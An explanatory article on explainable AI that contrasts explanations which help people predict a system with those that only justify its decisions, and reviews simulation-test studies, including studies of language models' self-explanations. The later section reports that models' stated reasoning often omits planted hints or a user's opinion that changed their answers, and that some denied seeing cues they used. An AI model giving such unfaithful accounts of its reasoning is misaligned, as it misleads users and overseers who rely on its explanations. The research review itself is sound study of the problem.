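# Which explanations help users anticipate AI behaviour and which merely justify decisions

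## What is the difference between explaining what a system will do and justifying what it did?

An explanation of an AI system's output answers a why-question, such as why the system gave a picture one label and not another, or why it recommended a smaller dose of a drug. The field that tries to produce such answers is called explainable AI, and its oldest examples are medical advice programs from the 1970s. People want explanations for different reasons. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed over 250 social-science publications on explanation. One view in that literature, which goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, is that people look for a stable model of someone or something so that they can predict and control it. People also use explanations to persuade and to assign blame, and Miller points out that the speaker may be trying to win trust while the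 listener is trying to understand.

### Three answers to a refused applicant

Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide loan applications, and the system refuses an applicant. She asks three members of staff why. A clerk says that the system approves people whose monthly debt payments are less than 40 per cent of their income and refuses everyone else, and that hers are 46 per cent. The branch manager says that the bank stands by the refusal because a responsible lender does not add to the debts of people who are already stretched. The complaints officer says that the refusal was regrettable, but that a credit agency had supplied a file that the bank had no way of knowing was out of date.

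The clerk's answer lets her work out what will happen if she pays off her car and applies again, and what will happen to her brother, whose debts take up half his wages. She can also find out if the answer is wrong, because it rules out certain decisions. The manager's answer may persuade her that the refusal was reasonable, or she may object that the bank has no business deciding what is good for her, but she still has to guess how much debt counts as "stretched". The complaints officer blames the agency, so the applicant can take the matter up there, but she has no better idea than before of what the system would do with a correct file.

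The clerk's answer has *predictive value*, meaning it improves a person's forecasts of what the system will do on new inputs. The manager offered a *justification*, which means accepting responsibility for a decision and arguing that it was right or acceptable. The complaints officer offered an *excuse*, which means admitting a bad outcome but placing its cause outside the decision-maker's control. Research on perceived fairness covers how justifications and excuses change people's opinion of a decision.

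Researchers measure an explanation's predictive value with simulation tests, in which people guess a system's outputs. People's sense of how well they can predict the system is a poor substitute. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 people the decisions of a program that sorted short restaurant comments into positive and negative. Each participant saw the program's word scores as coloured highlighting, the same scores as bar charts, or no explanation. They then predicted the program's decisions on new sentences and rated how predictable it seemed. Highlighting led to higher ratings than bar charts, but the format had no significant effect on how many predictions were right. When the researchers made the program partly random, predictions got worse but the ratings hardly changed. The plain correlation between ratings and correct predictions was close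 to zero (0.05), although a statistical model that allowed for trust and other factors found a moderate link.

### One job without the other

Miller uses a definition from the computer scientists Biran and Cotton, in which a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how the system reached it. A person can learn whether a decision was good without learning how the system made it, or the reverse.

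The manager's answer justifies a decision but doesn't help anyone predict one. Explanations that predict without justifying are just as easy to find. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) retells an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, in which an image classifier might reliably tell wolves from huskies in its test pictures by detecting snow in the background. Someone who knows this can predict that the classifier will label a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. The snow doesn't justify that label, and relying on it is a good reason to stop using the classifier. Similarly, a bank clerk who reveals that a system refuses everyone from a certain postcode gives customers an accurate way to predict refusals without justifying them.

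An explanation can both justify a decision and help users predict later ones. If the clerk had added that borrowers above the 40 per cent line have often failed to repay, the applicant would have had both the rule and an argument for it. An explanation can also do neither, as when "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" only restates the refusal. Excuses also differ in whether they help users predict what the system will do. "The system misreads any file more than a year old, and the agency keeps sending us old ones" shifts the blame, but it also lets users predict which files the system will misread.

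### Why a convincing account can mislead and a true one can fail

Both kinds of explanation also vary in *faithfulness* and *plausibility*. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The manager's remarks about stretched borrowers would sound just as sensible if the system had based its decision on postcode.

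A plausible but unfaithful explanation does the most damage when people would act on it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, a moral dilemma in which carrying straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to carry on, saying that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who took this respectable principle at face value would expect the model to carry on with the sexes swapped too. When the researchers swapped them, the model chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle had led to a wrong prediction, and a reader could not have seen this from the wording. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports a finding by Chen and colleagues that people found language models' explanations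 of their own answers very convincing, but that how convincing the explanations were had no correlation with how well they helped people predict the models.

An explanation can be true of one decision and still leave a person unable to predict the next, so faithfulness alone is not enough. Mayne and colleagues come close to treating it as enough when they propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, though this is a reasonable test of an explanation.

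One reason is that it may leave out too much. Suppose the system also refuses anyone who has changed jobs in the past six months, but the clerk told the applicant only that her debt payments exceeded the limit, which was true. She pays off the car, moves to a better-paid job, applies again and is refused again. Explanations normally leave things out. Miller reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are adept at picking one or two causes out of a great many, but here the speaker picks them for the listener. Weller wants a faithful explanation to hide no important details, and compares this to the courtroom oath to tell the whole truth, but admits that the standard is hard to make precise. He also warns that an organisation with its own interests can choose, from many faithful explanations, the one that suits it.

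An explanation can also give too much detail. If the bank's system combined the votes of several hundred decision trees, the clerk could print out every branch, but the applicant could not use such a complete account. Weller notes that a more faithful explanation may take its audience more time and effort to understand.

### What the early expert systems could and could not explain

Designers of expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as explicit rules and procedures, ran into this problem decades ago. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, developed at MIT in the 1970s, recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the effective one. The program could translate its own code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reproduces its account of a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition. According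 to the account, the program added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to a third list. This text was very faithful to what the program had done, because it came straight from the program's own record. But Swartout judged the record-keeping steps "more likely to confuse than enlighten a physician user", and the only hint that the program would cut the dose was the 0.67 reduction factor.

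The program's account of calcium was easier to use. If the level of calcium in the blood was above 10, or if the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set the reduction factor to 0.75. A doctor who had read this could predict that the program would lower the dose for the next patient with high calcium. But the doctor could not learn from it that high calcium matters because, like digitalis, it makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from the natural pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm. The programmers needed that knowledge to write the rule, but the program could run without it.

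Doctors wanted the missing part. In informal trials in the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Advisor and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which it could have answered. Others asked things like "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?", which it could not. (Swartout answered that one himself: the patient was due for surgery, and surgery can increase sensitivity to the drug.)

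*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) described a way to fill the gap. A second program wrote the Advisor's code by working down from abstract goals. It drew on one store of textbook facts, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and another of methods, such as how to anticipate a patient's sensitivity to a drug. It recorded each step from goal to code, and XPLAIN could use that record to find the medical reason for any part of the Advisor. Swartout called these reasons justifications. His use of the word is narrower than the one the bank manager illustrates, since it covers only reasons drawn from the principles of a subject and doesn't involve anyone taking responsibility. Both uses concern whether an action was sensible, which a description of the code does not show.

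An easier method was to write the explanations by hand and store them as text. Swartout noted that a programmer can change the code without updating the text, or change the text without updating the code, so the explanation may not match what the program does.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes MYCIN, an early program that advised on infections. One of its rules was that an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. The rule is enough to make a prediction, but MYCIN contained nothing about how living there leads to the infection. Mueller and colleagues report that doctors tended to ignore advice that came without a rationale, and that later designers set out to supply one. At one point they write that the early systems gave justifications but lacked explanations. Swartout, who worked on one of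 those systems, reported the opposite, that they could describe what they did but not justify it. The MYCIN rule supports his view.

Mueller and colleagues also warn in their review that some justifications build trust or secure reliance without helping users form a mental model, meaning a working picture of how the system behaves. Their example is an appeal to authority, in which doctors hear that a program draws on the knowledge of the nation's leading physicians. This claim may well get doctors to adopt the program, but it may be untrue, and even if it is true, they don't learn from it where the program is strong or weak.

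### Reliance, and whom an explanation is for

*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is more likely than the user to be right, and not otherwise. *Overreliance* means accepting its output when it is wrong. *Complacency* means checking the system less than its error rate warrants. For example, a loan officer overrelies on the system if she signs off a refusal that it based on another person's credit file. If the system gets one case in ten wrong and she opens one file in a hundred, she is complacent, even in a month when it makes no mistakes in her cases.

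Explanations do not reliably help people judge when to follow an AI. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations followed the AI's predictions more often but were no more accurate, because they became less discerning about when to follow them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched what they already thought, so even a good explanation may not help them anticipate what the AI will do.

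Some explanations are not meant to. Weller lists eight goals that people pursue under the name of transparency:

| Audience | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|
| Developer | Seeing how the system works, in order to debug or improve it |
| User | Getting a sense of what the system does and why, in order to predict what it might do in unforeseen circumstances and to build trust |
| Society at large | Becoming comfortable with the system's strengths and limits |
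| User affected by one decision | Checking that the system worked properly and challenging the decision |
| Expert, such as a regulator | Auditing a decision in detail, particularly after something goes wrong |
| Not specified | Monitoring and testing against safety standards |
| User | Feeling comfortable with a decision and so continuing to use the system |
| User | Taking some action, such as buying a recommended product |

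Weller distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When the aim is to keep people comfortable enough to go on using a system, or to steer them towards a purchase, the user is the audience and the beneficiary is the deployer, the organisation that owns and releases the system. He considers the other six goals broadly good for society, provided the explanations are faithful. Prediction and comfort are less separate than the table suggests, since the goal that mentions prediction also mentions trust. Some requests for reasons also don't fit neatly into either category. Weller gives credit approval as an example of a decision that a person should be able to challenge, and an applicant disputing a refusal needs the bank's reasons as well as its rule.

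An explanation may comfort people even if it tells them nothing. Weller cites a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a busy library copier to make a few copies. When they gave no reason, 60 per cent of people let them in. When they added "because I'm in a rush", 94 per cent did. When they added "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone in the queue, 93 per cent did. Weller worries that a deployer could soothe its users with explanations of this kind. A lender that refuses an application "because it did not meet our lending criteria" is giving a reason of much the same form. The favour at the copier was small, so the result may not carry over to someone who has just been refused a loan.

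## Do explanations of single decisions help people predict a model's next output?

Before chatbots, researchers designed many methods that explain a single decision by a model by picking out what in the input led to it. These explanations offer more than a letter that only restates a refusal, which may soothe an applicant but would not raise her score on a simulation test. A common argument for them is that they help people understand the model. If so, people who see them should also get better at predicting it. From 2020 onwards, several groups tested whether people's predictions improved, and mostly they did not.

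### Two kinds of simulation test

Doshi-Velez and Kim outlined both kinds of test in 2017. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal ran them with a combination of controls that no earlier test had used.

In *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. Hase and Bansal's version had four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 inputs, each with its correct label and the model's output, but without explanations.
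2. She predicts the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, and may not look back at the examples.
3. She studies the same 16 examples again, now with an explanation of each output.
4. She predicts the outputs on the same new inputs a second time.

In *counterfactual simulation*, a person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. At the bank, she might see the file of an applicant the system refused and predict what it would do if he earned £500 more a month. Hase and Bansal's participants did this for up to 32 inputs without explanations, then repeated the task on the same inputs with an explanation of each original output.

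Both tests yield a *simulatability gain*:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If someone predicts 60 per cent of a model's outputs correctly before seeing explanations and 68 per cent afterwards, her gain is 8 percentage points. If the gain is negative, the explanations may have misled her.

### Four ways to get a flattering score

A person can do well on a poorly designed simulation test without learning anything from the explanations. Each of Hase and Bansal's controls rules out one way this can happen.

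The researchers kept the explained examples separate from the test items, because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, a popular explanation method, displays the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees its explanation of a test item can read off the output. Three earlier studies had used the same items for explanation and testing.

The round without explanations is a baseline. People learn something about a model just by seeing its outputs on 16 examples, and without this round the researcher would credit the explanations with everything they learned.

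Hase and Bansal also balanced the test items between correct and incorrect outputs. One of their models, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, was right about 81 per cent of the time. A participant who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would have predicted its output about 81 per cent of the time on an ordinary sample of reviews, but only 50 per cent of the time on the balanced test. In the counterfactual test, the alteration changed the output half the time, so participants could not do well by always repeating the original output.

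Finally, participants had to answer every item. If they could skip items, a rule that covers hardly anyone would look excellent. Suppose the bank's clerk had said only that the system approves anyone with no debts. People could answer for those applicants, skip the others, and get every answer right.

No group went through both rounds without explanations, so practice could account for part of any gain. Practice probably added little, since several of the gains were close to zero.

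### Five methods and two clear gains

The participants predicted models for two tasks. One was the film reviews, and the other used tabular data, meaning records with the same named facts about each person, to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation:

- LIME tries out many variations on an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Participants saw the five most important words or facts with their weights. This is a *feature attribution*, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output.
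- Anchor searches for a short rule, such as "the review contains this word", under which the model would very probably give the same output.
- The prototype method classifies an input by finding the stored case that it most resembles. Participants saw that case and any words or facts that mattered most to the match.
- The decision boundary method looks for a similar input that gets the opposite output, and lists the changes that lead from one to the other.
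- The composite method put the other four together.

The prototype method comes with its own model, so people who saw prototypes were predicting a different classifier from people who saw LIME.

Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates in person and collected 2,166 responses. All the students had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. It counts the same responses twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

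| | Film reviews | Tabular data | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

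Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. For LIME on tabular data p was .014, so if LIME made no difference, a change this large would turn up about 14 times in 1,000. For prototypes in counterfactual simulation p was .032. Both results need to be replicated, because among twenty comparisons about one should fall below the usual threshold of .05 by luck. The other methods may still help, since the margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points each way, wide enough to hide a gain that would matter in practice. Some participants also said that in the forward test they struggled to remember what they had learned.

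### What people learned instead

Individual test items suggest why the gains were so small. The model rated one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as words that supported this rating, and the altered version of the review kept both. Five of the six answers from people who saw LIME or prototypes were right, up from three before they saw the explanations.

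Another item went badly. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. In the altered version the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", and the output flipped to negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after the explanations, and no method had improved on the first round. Anchor's rule was that the review contained "bittersweet". The altered review did not, so the rule no longer applied. LIME gave the changed words such tiny weights that a reader would have expected the output to stay the same. Anchor had found a condition that was enough to produce the original output, whereas the participants needed to know which changes would undo it. (No critic would write "devoid events", and Hase and Bansal concede that their altered reviews often look unlike real ones.)

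People might do better if they could experiment on the model themselves. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let 173 online participants do this with models that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People get only about 60 per cent of these reviews right, while the models got nearly 90 per cent right, so participants' own opinions of a review were little help in guessing a model's output. In the training phase, participants guessed the output, then rewrote the review to push the model towards the opposite answer. As they typed, they could see the model's confidence change and, in the groups that got explanations, the highlighting of important words change too. In 90 minutes, a typical participant saw the model's outputs on about 225 versions of reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, which put less strain on memory.

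Participants still could not reliably predict either model's output. One was a linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Participants who saw those weights guessed its output correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, against 53.1 per cent for those who saw no explanation. Random guessing would give about 50. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that faithful explanations are enough, because the weights were exactly what the model used. The other model was BERT, a neural network for text. Participants who saw no explanation of it scored 57.1 per cent, compared with 56.4 for those who saw LIME and 56.6 for those who saw integrated gradients, another feature attribution method.

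Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, and showed one group the 20 words that the linear model tied most strongly to each label, along with highlighting based on its weights. In the test phase this group flipped BERT's output on 31.6 per cent of reviews, compared with 12.4 per cent for people without explanations and 7.7 per cent for people who had trained with LIME. Yet they predicted BERT's outputs no better than anyone else. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without understanding how all the factors combine. Changing a few strong words may be enough to flip the output, but predicting it requires weighing every word in the review. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on models that estimated property values, in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

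The word lists described how the model behaved in general, like the bank clerk's rule about debt. LIME and integrated gradients describe one decision at a time, and neither helped people predict or manipulate BERT in the test phase.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found a similar split with a much simpler system. They invented a program that advised people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual, depending on factors such as exercise, sleep and temperature. Forty-five healthy adults imagined themselves as patients and worked through 18 cases. One group saw rules, which gave the threshold at which the advice would have changed. Another group saw two past cases, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. The remaining group got no explanation. All of them then faced 30 new cases, and for each one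 predicted the advice and named the factor behind it.

Rules made people significantly better at naming the decisive factor (p < .001), but neither rules nor examples significantly improved their predictions of the advice (p = .264). With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The task may also have been too easy, since people without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Most participants who got explanations said they were hard to apply to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. Medical students had asked the same of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor forty years earlier.

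### Ratings are a poor guide

In these experiments, people's answers about whether an explanation helped were not informative, although asking them would take much less work than running a simulation test. Hase and Bansal had participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system had reached its output. LIME and the composite method got the highest ratings for both types of data. On tabular data, the composite's average rating was 5.10, but its gain in prediction accuracy was a third of a percentage point.

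Ratings of individual explanations were no better at indicating whether participants would predict the model's output correctly. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, when a participant rated an explanation 5 instead of 4, the change in her chance of predicting correctly was somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for tabular data was almost the same. Hase and Bansal point out that this does not rule out a weak link between ratings and correct predictions.

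In the insulin experiment, people who saw rules reported understanding the system better than people who saw no explanation did. But across all participants, felt understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−.007). Schuff and colleagues later found much the same for ratings of how predictable a program seemed in their restaurant-comment experiment.

People can also make worse decisions when they see explanations they like. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study in which participants matched papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text believed it helped them, but they made statistically worse choices.

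### From predicting an AI to deciding with it

People usually want to make good decisions with an AI's help, and doing well on a task that asks them to predict its output may not mean they will. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared prediction and decision tasks directly. They used a simulated AI that judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and was right three times in four. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

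In one experiment, 183 people saw a photograph of a meal, its true fat content and an explanation that either showed similar meals or listed ingredients, then guessed the AI's answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who saw ingredient lists (p = .01). The prediction task alone would have given a designer no reason to choose one kind of explanation over the other.

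A designer who went by people's preferences would have chosen badly. In the prediction task 62 per cent preferred the AI that showed similar meals, but among people making real decisions 63 per cent preferred the one that listed ingredients, which left them worse at catching its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this comes down to effort. Predicting the AI forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the AI's answer. (Experiments on overreliance take up this problem.)

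Their prediction task was weak by Hase and Bansal's standards. Participants predicted the AI's output for a meal while seeing the explanation for that same meal, and there was no round without explanations. The task therefore measured how well people could interpret an explanation in front of them. A forward simulation with new, unexplained meals might have shown a difference between the two kinds of explanation. The experiment does show that equal scores on such a task don't guarantee equally good decisions.

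### Simulation tests since 2025

All these results predate chatbots. The systems chose between two answers, and the explanations were weights, highlighted words, rules or examples. Researchers still use the tests, however. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, defines forward and counterfactual simulation in essentially the same way and applies the counterfactual test to explanations of language models' answers.

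Testing people is expensive, so many researchers now use another model, called a simulator, to make the predictions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the simulator is a trained model with the same architecture as the one it predicts. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give reasons to distrust simulators' scores when the simulator is a language model. They balanced correct and incorrect outputs, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50 per cent. Simulators given only the task and the label names, without explanations or examples of the model's outputs, still scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. To do that, a simulator must match at least 40 per cent of the model's mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed the scores only slightly.

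When the researchers replaced the label names with codes such as "Class_1", an explanation that only revealed which label each code stood for beat every real explanation method. People could also predict a model's output correctly because they make the same mistake it does, since a sarcastic review might fool both a reader and a classifier. Comparing the results with a round without explanations accounts for this, because shared mistakes raise the score in both rounds.

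In *Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues had 69 people predict the moves of an AI that played an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. Marking each prediction right or wrong treats a near miss like a wild guess, so they measured the difference between the AI's scores for the square it chose and the square the participant predicted. Each score was the AI's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. This measure showed a visible difference between two versions of the explanations on six of 17 predictions, compared with only one for right-or-wrong marking.

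Most of the difference came from a display of the five squares the AI had scored highest for the move it had just made. On three of the six predictions, the game continued along the same lines, and one of those squares was usually a good guess for the next move. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game. The display had explained the AI's previous move accurately, but it led people to wrongly pick squares from the outdated list significantly more often than people who had not seen it.

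Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people predicted a language model's next answer more accurately when they could read its written explanation of its first answer. They gave people a yes-or-no question, the model's answer and a reworded question, and told them to predict the model's next answer rather than give their own.

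## Do language models' explanations of their own answers help predict what they will do?

A *self-explanation* is a chatbot's own account, in ordinary sentences, of why it gave an answer. Some models write it after the answer. Others first reason step by step in a *chain of thought*, which researchers often treat as an explanation too. Unlike a highlighted word, a self-explanation can state a general reason, such as "the patient is over 60", and users can ask about anything they find unclear. The main reason to doubt self-explanations is that they often omit factors that influenced the answer.

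### What models leave out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted a cue in a question, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), these cues significantly shifted models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. Later models, built to reason at length, sometimes denied seeing any cue while using it.

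Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that two Qwen models often failed to mention what had changed their answers. The researchers took online posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong, and added a line giving the user's own opinion. Where this line had strongly shifted a model's verdict, they asked the model why it had answered as it did. Qwen3-8B mentioned the user's opinion in 1 per cent of these cases, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in none. On exam questions with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", the models mentioned the hint in 9 and 38 per cent of cases respectively. Someone who trusted these explanations would expect the same verdict if the user gave no opinion, and would often be wrong.

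An explanation that omits something can still be useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. Mayne and colleagues object that tests with planted hints work only while the hints still fool models, which happens less as models improve. They propose measuring how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour.

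### Normalised simulatability gain

A plain simulatability gain is hard to compare across models, because a predictor who is already right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose a predictor gets 70 per cent of a model's answers right without explanations and 79 per cent with them. The normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations have removed 30 per cent of the errors. A rise from 90 to 93 per cent also gives 0.30. The measure counts only the net change, so correcting 12 predictions in 100 and spoiling 3 gives the same result as correcting 9 and spoiling none. The gain is negative if explanations spoil more predictions than they correct. When the predictor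 is nearly perfect without explanations, the denominator is tiny and the result is unstable.

The measure also depends on how the inputs are altered. Inserting random words can produce nonsense, and when Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method of generating alterations on breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent records. Alterations that stray too far from the original question test things the explanation doesn't cover. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea is that 2 grams is more than 1. This doesn't help predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the explanation doesn't include a weight for the dollar bill.

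They avoided both problems by using real records. Six of their seven datasets were tables of facts about people, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. In their counterfactual simulation test, the altered version of each record was another real record that differed in at most two facts. They tested each of 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset. Five language models, mostly small or mid-sized and including some of the 18, did the predicting.

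Explanations from all 18 models helped predict what the models would do. The normalised gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of plain accuracy. Bigger models gave more helpful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. The average gain varied widely by subject; it was 42.8 per cent on diabetes records and 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations gave no measurable gain on some datasets.

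Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated this part by considering a hypothetical predictor that knew each model's most common answer to every question. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would reach a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent using explanations. Inconsistency therefore accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

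### Explanations that fooled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading. The rate was highest for very small models, at up to 15.1 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. One example is GPT-5.2's appeal to a principle of not taking active measures, which it dropped when the men and women in the dilemma swapped places. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on that dilemma.

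The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts relevant to a task, even though the example looks like a model hiding a bias. They compared how often explanations misled when a particular fact changed and when it stayed the same. On income records, changes in education and occupation raised the rate, while changes in race, sex and age made almost no difference. In the moral dilemmas, changes touching on social values raised it only slightly.

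How often explanations mislead matters more to users than why they do. About one explanation in 13 (7.7 per cent) strongly suggests the wrong prediction, and it may read just like the others. In a preliminary analysis, explanations helped more when the model had stated higher confidence, so low stated confidence may give users some warning.

### Does a model know something about itself that others don't?

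An explanation might help predict a model's behaviour just because it gives sensible grounds for an answer, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family of the model explained | Its own explanations | Explanations by other families |
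|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than another model's explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Some of the advantage may come from the hidden reasoning that many models write before answering, but the Gemma 3 models write none and still had a small advantage.

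In each model family in the table, other models' explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the predictive value therefore came from a good account of why someone might give that answer, which a capable outsider can write without knowing anything about the model's inner workings.

### What people gained

The predictors in that experiment were language models. Hong and Roth tested people as well, using general-knowledge questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". They took 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained, and made seven altered versions of each. Three language models wrote one version each, and the other four versions followed rules from linguistics, such as adding a relevant fact or changing "all birds" to "some birds". Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers before and after seeing its explanations.

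| How the follow-up question arose | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Made a quantity or degree stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
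| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each type of follow-up contributed 100 predictions per round, so the overall gain was about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be luck. The second round repeated the first round's questions, so practice may also have helped. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale between the rounds, so a user who judged by confidence would think the explanations had helped a great deal.

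Participants also wrote down how they had made each prediction. They did best when an explanation stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up. They struggled when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had passed over. One person could not tell whether a dealer could still buy a Boeing 737-800, because the explanation had only said "if all conditions align". Some explanations turned right predictions into wrong ones. After reading a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant predicted that the model would call police work dangerous, and it did not. (Fluent explanations can also persuade people to accept a decision, which is a separate problem.)

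Hong and Roth also ran the test with two language models as simulators, and reported much larger gains of about 30 percentage points for the weaker one, GPT-3.5, and 15 for the stronger, GPT-4.1. The scoring inflates these gains, because the simulators could answer that they were unable to guess, which counted as wrong, whereas people had to answer every time. In one typical condition, nearly all of the weaker simulator's gain came from attempting more items. It attempted 57 per cent of them without explanations and 91 per cent with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy on the items it attempted rose only from 84 to 88 per cent.

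### Step-by-step reasoning, short justifications and quoted sentences

In that experiment, step-by-step reasoning helped the simulators no more than a short justification written after the answer. The weaker simulator gained 30.2 points from reasoning and 31.5 from justifications, and the stronger one gained 14.9 and 15.6.

Five months later the same researchers got a very different result. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small open models answered questions about a Wikipedia passage, or abstained if the passage held no answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted their exact answers to a second question about the same passage. The models' step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, while justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4 points.

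The experiment also tested feature attributions put into words. A program removed or changed parts of the passage to find which mattered most for the answer, and a template turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Quoting the most important sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most important word had no effect. When another language model rewrote the selected evidence as a smoother sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

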